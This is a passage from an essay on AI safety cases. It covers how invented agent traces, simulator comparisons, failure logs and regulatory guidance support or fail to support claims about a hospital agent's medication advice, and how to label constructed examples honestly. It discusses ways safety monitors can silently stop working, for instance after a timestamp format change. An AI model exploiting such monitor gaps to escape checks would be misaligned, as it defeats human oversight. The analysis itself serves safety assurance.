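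To turn the trace into a test, the hospital keeps the patient's message and the old panel, deletes the steps the author wrote for the agent, and has a real agent supply its own. Mirto and colleagues accept trajectories from both test scenarios and field operation at this link, so a synthetic episode run by a real agent counts as an observation, but only of the agent in the test setting.

Engineers could support part of this claim without many runs. A check that compares two times is simple enough for formal verification, which means proving that a component has some property for every input in a model of it. They could prove that the check rejects any message whose data are too old. That would be stronger evidence about the check than a long series of tests, but the claim also depends on facts outside the proof:

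- The timestamps have to be correct.
- The agent must have no way to reach the patient without passing through the check.
- The software has to recognise which messages contain medication advice. "You can skip tonight's tablet" does, although it names no drug.

The monitor's own logs are poor evidence that the timestamps are correct, because the monitor reads the same timestamps. Staff would need to compare a sample of them with the laboratory's records. To check the third condition, somebody would have to read messages that the software had classified as harmless.

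Because the claim includes the word "only", one message based on a 90-minute-old panel would refute it, and no number of successful runs could prove it. A claim that fewer than one in 1,000 messages fail this way is easier to test, since about 3,000 representative runs without a failure would support it at 95 percent confidence.

Even if the claim is true, a patient could come to harm. The agent in the medical trace would fail to alert a clinician even with a fresh panel, so the safety case needs a separate argument about escalation.

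### When the claim lapses

For Mirto and colleagues, the claim lapses when the hospital changes the tool's data format or the freshness policy. Suppose an update to the records system replaces the time of the blood draw with the time the agent retrieved the panel. Every panel would then appear new, so the monitor would stop blocking anything and its logs would look better than before the update.

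Evidence can also stop supporting a claim when policy changes. If the hospital reduces the limit from 60 minutes to 30, tests that used the old limit no longer show that the agent complies. They also don't show whether the laboratory can supply new panels quickly enough for the agent to be useful.

The hazard and the test script still apply after both changes, but the hospital has to run the test again and collect new logs. The constructed trace also still applies, because it contains no observations that could go out of date.

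Mirto and colleagues warn about evidence that stays on file after the tools, the agent's sources of knowledge or the escalation procedures have changed. The system still appears to comply with the rules, but that judgment rests on outdated evidence. A new model should also trigger a review, since Dubey's monitor fell to chance-level performance when applied to a different model.

Deciding which changes matter is harder. Mirto and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for agents, whose tools and memory may change constantly. A hospital that repeated every test after every update might never finish testing. Mirto and colleagues list the changes that would invalidate this claim, and doing the same for each claim at least limits retesting to the claims an update affects.

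### How a simulator earns credit

Developers of self-driving cars also rely on simulated tests, and they can compare the results with tests on real roads. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure for this called risk estimation fidelity. Let $\hat{\theta}^s$ be the failure rate estimated from simulation and $\hat{\theta}^r$ the rate estimated from road tests, using the same statistical method for both. The simulator meets the standard if

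$$\Pr\left(|\hat{\theta}^s-\hat{\theta}^r| \leq \epsilon\right) \geq 1-\alpha,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference and $1-\alpha$ is the required confidence.

The two estimates can differ because of chance in the simulated tests, chance in the road tests, or bias in the simulator. More tests reduce the effects of chance, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with invented numbers. They count near misses as failures, allow a difference of 2 percentage points and require 95 percent confidence.

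| Comparison | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Probability of a difference within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 0.83 |
| More simulated tests | The same 17 of 500 | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 0.91 |
| Improved simulator | The same 17 of 500 | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 0.95 |

Only the improved simulator passes. The developers then run it 50,000 times and observe 1,415 near misses (2.83 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the simulated rate is 2.7 to 3.0 percent. To estimate the rate on the road, they widen that interval by 2 percentage points on each side, which gives 0.7 to 5.0 percent. The confidence falls to 90 percent because either the interval or the comparison with the road could be wrong.

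With the same approximation, the 500 road tests alone give a 90 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.7 percent, which is narrower than the interval that uses the 50,000 simulated runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest improving the result with a smaller tolerance or more simulated tests. More simulated tests would barely help, because nearly all the interval's width comes from the tolerance. The developers can't reduce the tolerance much without collecting more road data. With 500 road tests and a near-miss rate of 3.4 percent, even a perfect simulator with unlimited runs couldn't pass with a tolerance below about 1.6 percentage points.

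The procedure also allows developers to adjust the simulator and compare it with the same road tests again. After several rounds, the simulator might fit those 500 tests well and others badly, so a new set of road tests would be a fairer check.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similar failure rates can come from very different failures. They add that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a real hazard that the simulator misses could be catastrophic. Their measure treats both errors equally, and they suggest changing this in later work.

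A hospital could adapt the method by running its agent both in a simulated ward and in shadow mode on a real one, where the agent drafts advice but nobody sends it. If the agent relied on old panels about equally often in both, the hospital would have some reason to trust the simulator on that behavior. OpenAI compared its deployment simulations with later production rates for a similar purpose. A constructed trace cannot be validated this way, because no agent ran and there is no simulated rate to compare.

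### What a failure log leaves out

Real data can also provide weaker support for a claim than they seem to. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much it matters if a log doesn't record which kind of error a car's safety monitor made. Let $p$ be the probability of a needless intervention and $q$ the probability of a missed one.

Their illustrative example uses conservative Bayesian inference. Before seeing any data, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The assessor also assumes that each kind of error has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$. The assessor wants to reach 95 percent confidence that the total error rate is below an acceptable limit.

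Whether the log records the kind of error makes no difference as long as the monitor makes no errors. But suppose the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore 95 percent confidence, the calculation then requires roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't record the kind of error, and about 10 trillion if it does.

The reason is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed results for given values of $p$ and $q$. If one of $n$ decisions was a needless intervention, the two logs give

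$$\text{kind unknown: } (p+q)(1-p-q)^{n-1}, \qquad \text{kind known: } p\,(1-p-q)^{n-1}.$$

A monitor that meets the target might make nearly all its errors by failing to intervene, and its probability $p$ of intervening needlessly could be as low as $10^{-15}$. A single needless intervention is therefore strong evidence that the monitor being assessed is not of this kind. The first formula does not show this possibility because it combines the two kinds of error. If the assessor cannot rule out $p=0$, no number of later successes restores the confidence lost after a needless intervention.

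An assessor with an incomplete log can avoid this false optimism by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of errors and using the lowest confidence that results. For example, two errors of unknown kind could be two needless interventions, two missed ones, or one of each.

These numbers are for an extreme requirement, and Salako and Muhammad did not take them from a real fleet. A hospital agent would need far fewer decisions to meet a reasonable target.

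Classifying an intervention can require simulation. If a car brakes and does not crash, that outcome does not show whether the braking was necessary. Analysts have to use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad point out that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive.

The hospital has an easier task. It can keep the advice that the freshness check blocked, wait for the new panel, and ask a clinician whether the new results would have changed the advice. If not, the block was unnecessary on that occasion. This requires clinical judgment but no simulation of the patient.

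### What regulators expect

Medical regulators place much emphasis on evidence from a product's whole life. Mirto and colleagues describe the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, which imposes binding duties to document a device and monitor it after it reaches the market. A simulation before release cannot replace that monitoring, however closely it matches a real ward.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has final guidance on predetermined change control plans for devices that use AI. Mirto and colleagues say this guidance makes change control an explicit expectation. The FDA also has non-binding draft guidance on managing the software throughout its life. Both bear on the medication claim, because a hospital can know its evidence has expired only if someone tracks changes.

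Mirto and colleagues find that regulatory documents are fairly clear about the need for traceability, change control and evidence from use. They are much less specific about how an agent's developer should combine trajectories, monitor logs and records of human overrides into something a reviewer can assess. A constructed trace could help document why a requirement exists, but it cannot supply evidence from use.

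Salako and Muhammad summarise two safety standards for cars that address different sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, and calls for evidence about individual software components. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It calls for verification, validation, and further safety work once the vehicle is in operation. The medical agent's problem is closer to the second kind, since every tool can work correctly while the agent relies on an old panel.

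### Whether structure exposes weak evidence

Advocates of safety cases argue that writing out the reasoning makes weak evidence easier to find. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, developed templates for doing this with autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their method divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A "side claim" explains why a piece of evidence supports a specific claim.

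If the hospital cited the medical trace as evidence that its freshness check works, it would have to state in the side claim that the trace records what the check did. A reviewer could see that this is false. In a long report without explicit side claims, a reviewer might mistake the trace for a test result.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask assessors to write down "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log entry showing the agent gave advice on a 90-minute-old panel. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false, such as a test suite with too few old panels.

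A constructed trace is a good way to present an undercutting defeater. The trace in which an update makes every panel look new shows how the medication claim could fail while all the logs look good. The hospital can decide to check the timestamps after each update without knowing how often this happens. But it needs a test of the updated system to answer the objection, and another constructed trace in which the check works cannot replace that test.

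The opposing worry is that a well-organised argument can make poor evidence look convincing. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only give a decision bureaucratic approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses a similar objection by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. The paper replies that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired.

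The reply reasonably describes good practice, but the paper also criticises much of the existing work on AI for falling short of it. Many proposed safety cases focus on whether to release a finished model. They argue that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem, with little about how earlier decisions reduced the risk. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where engineers rely on careful design throughout development as well as on crash-free tests. According to the paper, one published AI safety case attached evidence directly to a claim that the system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

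The paper's example shows why a diagram needs close reading. Some boxes contain claims that developers have controlled the risks of deception and of help with weapons. Several of the evidence boxes beneath them have placeholders such as "X%" where a result should go. Placeholders are fine in an illustration, and they show a developer what to measure. But if someone replaced one with a number from an invented episode, the diagram would look complete. The notation requires evidence boxes to refer to data or results, so a reviewer who enforced that rule would reject the number.

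*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also disputes the idea, which it attributes to Bowen and colleagues, that a developer could present one convincing safety case and then stop testing. It points out that military safety work continues after equipment enters service. An agent's tools may change every month, so a safety case that nobody updates would soon be out of date.

OpenAI has begun to build safety cases into its procedures. In September 2026, it said developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls that such documentation would have to assess: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release.

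The September guidelines include some protection against paper safety. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a "dissent report" in which another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect.

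These rules address the right weaknesses, since they require someone to look for defeaters and connect the argument to a decision. But the person who writes the dissent report and the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. According to 卜, the guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. That access matters because a summary may not show whether an alarm came from a running monitor or from the person who wrote the example.

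Reviewers also need enough time and expertise to use that access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to review cases as one of three unsolved problems, along with immature methods and the lack of reliable ways to assure more dangerous systems. Better review could reveal that a developer lacks good evidence for a claim, but not how to make the system safe.

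## How to present a constructed trace honestly

Most people who come across a constructed trace see only the paper, and many see only its abstract, though auditors may be able to read the developer's files. Some readers will think the episode happened, and others will know it was invented but still overestimate how likely it is. A clear label helps prevent the first mistake but does much less to prevent the second.

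### How detail misleads

Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, yet people often judge the longer story more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, which fits Linda's description better but can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

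Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman described patients to 103 practising physicians and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 percent of the physicians who saw both options ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

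Another of their experiments is closer to a constructed trace. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14 percent. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension, averaging 0.47 percent. The analysts already knew that both events were hypothetical, so labeling them as hypothetical would have added no information.

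The invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, and such causal links can affect how probable events seem. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 percent of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 percent. In the medical trace, readers learn about the old kidney test before the unsafe advice, so they may wrongly assume that the test led to the advice.

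Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios bias people towards outcomes with one clear chain of steps and against outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who pictures the old panel may forget misread messages, wrong records and other routes to unsafe advice. A trace can therefore make one route seem too likely and the total risk too small. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

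People make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. In one version of the health survey question, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, and 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 percent made the error, and 11 percent did if they first estimated how many were over 55. Some psychologists think this is largely because "probability" has several everyday meanings, so some of the original errors may have been misunderstandings of the question.

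Authors can use counts whichever explanation is right. They could write, for example, that if 12 episodes in 1,000 contained unsafe advice, at most 12 could contain both unsafe advice and a missed shift handover. They should add that the figure of 12 is also invented.

These percentages don't measure the share of readers whom a trace will mislead. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results give no unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. Their experiments resemble executed synthetic episodes because real people responded to invented situations.

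Research on charitable giving doesn't support the stronger claim that one vivid case always outweighs statistics. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference in effectiveness between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child affected people's emotions without making them willing to donate more. Donating is different from judging a probability, so the conjunction experiments are a better guide to how people read a trace.

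### Fictional patients without a label

A recent case in medicine shows what can happen when authors don't say that an episode is invented. From 2000, *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, published short accounts of patients to teach doctors about rare childhood conditions. In 2026 the journal issued corrections to 138 of these articles, whose patients had never existed (Retraction Watch, *A medical journal says the case reports it has published for 25...*, 2026). According to Gizmodo, articles in other journals had cited at least 61 of the cases, presenting them as fact in 218 citations.

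The Canadian Paediatric Society says that nobody intended to mislead readers, and it distinguishes the teaching articles from "case reports" as medical journals use the term. But the articles had no disclaimer, and the society accepts that readers understandably thought the patients were real. In IJB's *‘Deeply troubling’*, an investigation from the University of Toronto, the physician David Juurlink says fictional teaching cases are not a problem if the journal discloses them at publication.

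Adding a label years later is harder. Medical Brief reported that copies of the articles in PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers, still had nothing to indicate that the cases were fictional. For new articles, the Canadian Paediatric Surveillance Program's *Submission guidelines for Surveillance Highlights in Paediatrics & Child Health* (2026) now specify a "short fictional clinical vignette".

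A constructed trace is easily separated from its disclaimer, for example when someone copies the table into a slide but not the paragraph explaining that no agent ran.

### What to call it

The name "case study" can also suggest that the events were real. In *Case Study Research in Software Engineering* (*Information and Software Technology*, 2021), Wohlin examined 100 recent articles whose authors had called their work a case study and judged that 47 were not. All but one of these lacked a real-life setting, often because the researchers had tried out a tool on a small scale or analysed old data from software archives. The other was action research, because the researcher had taken part in the events.

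Wohlin classified the articles alone and grants that someone else might judge some of them differently. But Rico (2024) reports in *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* that Wohlin and Rainer later got a similar result. They found that only about half of the studies labelled as case studies deserved the label, and that about 40 percent were small-scale evaluations. Rico applied their checklist to ten conference papers and found five clear case studies.

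Wohlin proposes defining a case study as an empirical investigation that uses several data collection methods to study a present-day phenomenon in its real-life context. Under this definition, the investigator takes no active role in the case. A constructed trace does not meet this definition because it has no data and no real setting, and its author decides everything that happens.

A reader who sees "case study" on a paper about hospital agents can't tell whether it means a study of a real agent or a teaching example. Many readers will know the second sense from business schools, which is some reason to keep the term, but Rico points out that correct labels also help researchers who combine the results of earlier studies. Someone collecting evidence on hospital agents could easily count the medical trace as a study of a real one.

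Wohlin suggests the labels "evaluation" and "illustration" for small-scale work. "Illustration" suits a constructed trace better than "case study", but a real incident can also illustrate a point, so readers can't tell from the label where the events came from. "Constructed example" makes the origin clear. "Constructed trace" is also accurate, but authors need to define it. Authors who want their paper to appear in searches for case studies could use "constructed case study", as long as they never drop the word "constructed".

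### Testing one survey's disclosure

Mirto and colleagues use that phrase in a table near the start of their survey, which sorts their statements into four layers of evidence.

| Layer | Content | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings from the literature | Counts and distributions over the 262 papers | Descriptive; dependent on the search and on one person's screening |
| Taxonomy | The five dimensions of validation | The authors' own synthesis; tested only for whether people can apply it consistently |
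| Recommendations | Research agenda and proposed measures | Interpretation, not derived from the counts alone |
| Constructed case studies | The three traces | Not empirical evidence |

The review says that only the first layer follows directly from the 262 papers it covers. This is useful because a reader might otherwise give the traces some of the authority of the literature review.

In a later table, Mirto and colleagues give the status of individual claims in the case studies. They mark the demonstration of safety monitoring in simulation and on a physical testbed as "literature-supported" and name two studies. They mark the fog episode as a "constructed combination". They label the limits of 60 minutes, 0.02 and 0.95 "illustrative policy values" and give their source as "None; example values only". An explicit "None" is better than an empty cell, which could mean that the authors forgot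 a citation.

Such a table is only as reliable as its citations. Mirto and colleagues cite Draelos and colleagues for the claim that a model's answers depend on wording, but that study did not test this. A status label shows that a source exists, but somebody still has to check what the source found.

The captions are also good. Each begins by calling the table a constructed trace and adds that the thresholds are illustrative, so anyone who copies the table with its caption copies the disclosure too. The weakest phrase is in the caption of the medical trace, which describes the trace as "consistent with" the failures that Draelos and colleagues documented. Physicians in that study rated most replies as not unsafe, so a trace in which the agent gave good advice would be just as consistent with the study as a whole. It would be clearer to say that the authors based one step on failures observed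 in chatbots and invented the rest.

The abstract is less careful. In it, Mirto and colleagues say that failure patterns in the literature motivated three "case studies" that provide "operational illustrations", but they don't say that the traces are constructed. Someone who reads only the abstract could reasonably picture three agents at work in a hospital, a factory and a highway control room. One sentence would prevent this: "Three constructed examples, not recorded from running agents, illustrate how these problems could arise in medical care, industry and highway monitoring."

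An earlier version of the survey shows why captions are not enough. Mirto and colleagues labeled the traces as constructed in the captions and stated in the text that they were not incident reports. But they also wrote that the recurrence of the five dimensions across the three domains "shows" that their taxonomy captures real concerns in deployment. That recurrence was certain because they had built it into the traces. In the current version, they say only that the traces illustrate how the taxonomy applies.

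The current version also gives the counts behind the rates 0.08 and 0.91, which the earlier version left out. The earlier version's note on thresholds called the example limits "representative", a poor choice of word because the values don't describe any measured population.

### A procedure for authors

An author can avoid most of these problems by taking six steps before publishing a trace:

1. State in the abstract and the caption that the trace is constructed. If the trace is the main subject of the paper, say so in the title too.
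2. Mark each claim as observed, literature-supported, constructed or illustrative. For claims from the literature, say what kind of system the source studied.
3. Give the numerator, denominator and source of every rate, even if the source is the author's imagination.
4. Justify each threshold, or show how the outcome changes when the threshold does.
5. Add one harmful episode that the monitors miss and one harmless episode that they block.
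6. Say what data would be needed to estimate a failure rate.

For the medical trace, the record of claims could begin like this.

| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sometimes give patients unsafe advice | Literature-supported, for chatbots only | Draelos and colleagues; physicians' ratings of 888 replies |
| The renal panel is 105 minutes old | Constructed | None; the authors chose the age |
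| Medication advice needs a panel no more than 60 minutes old | Illustrative | None; example value |
| All five defects occur in one episode | Constructed | None |
| The escalation rule recognises that the patient needs a clinician | Constructed | None; nobody ran the rule |

No claim in this table is "observed" in an agent. The last row matters most, because readers can easily mistake a monitor's response for a test result.

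Justifying the 60-minute limit would require a clinical reason, which the authors may not have, but they can still report the value at which the outcome changes. The freshness check blocks the medical agent under any limit below 105 minutes. The rate rule escalates the industrial case under any limit below 0.08, and the coordination monitor flags the highway agent under any target above 10 in 11 (about 0.909). Readers can then see that a 90-minute freshness limit, for example, would also have blocked the medical agent.

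The extra episodes can be short. For the missed one, suppose the renal panel is only 20 minutes old but comes from another patient's blood, because someone mislabelled the sample. The values are normal, so the escalation rule does not trigger a call to a clinician. The agent classifies the symptom the same way however the patient words it, the record is complete, and the nurses receive the follow-up task on time. None of the five monitors raises an alert, and the patient gets advice based on someone else's test results.

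In the harmless case, a patient whose kidney function has been stable for weeks asks whether to keep taking the same dose. The panel is 105 minutes old, so the freshness check blocks the reply. A new panel arrives an hour later with the same values, and the agent gives the advice it would have given before.

These episodes are also invented, so they don't provide error rates. But a table in which every defect triggers an alarm could lead readers to conclude that the monitors are perfect, and these episodes prevent that.

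The statement about missing data can be one sentence: "To estimate how often the agent gives unsafe advice, a hospital would need a random sample of episodes from the agent's use and a clinician's judgment of each." This is more helpful than a general call for further research because a hospital could act on it.

The 0.08 figure shows how easily a summary can lose all this information. Someone describing the industrial trace might write:

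> In the industrial case study, the agent's unsafe-action rate reached 0.08, four times the acceptable level, and the monitor escalated the case.

The arithmetic is correct, but "case study" and "reached" suggest that someone measured the rate. "Acceptable level" suggests that a plant had adopted the limit, and the final clause suggests that a monitor was running. The decimal also hides how few actions the rate covers. An accurate version would be:

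> In a constructed example, the authors assume that 2 of an agent's last 25 recommendations about drive settings were unsafe, a rate of 0.08. This exceeds their example limit of 0.02, so the proposed monitor would refer the case to a person. They ran neither the agent nor the monitor, so the 0.08 is not an estimate of how often such an agent fails.

Adding a confidence interval to the 0.08 would make the sentence worse, unless the author explained that the interval shows only how uncertain a real result of 2 in 25 would be. An interval normally describes the uncertainty in a sample, and here there was no sample. The accurate version is more than twice as long as the misleading one, so if an abstract doesn't have room for it, the author can leave the number out.
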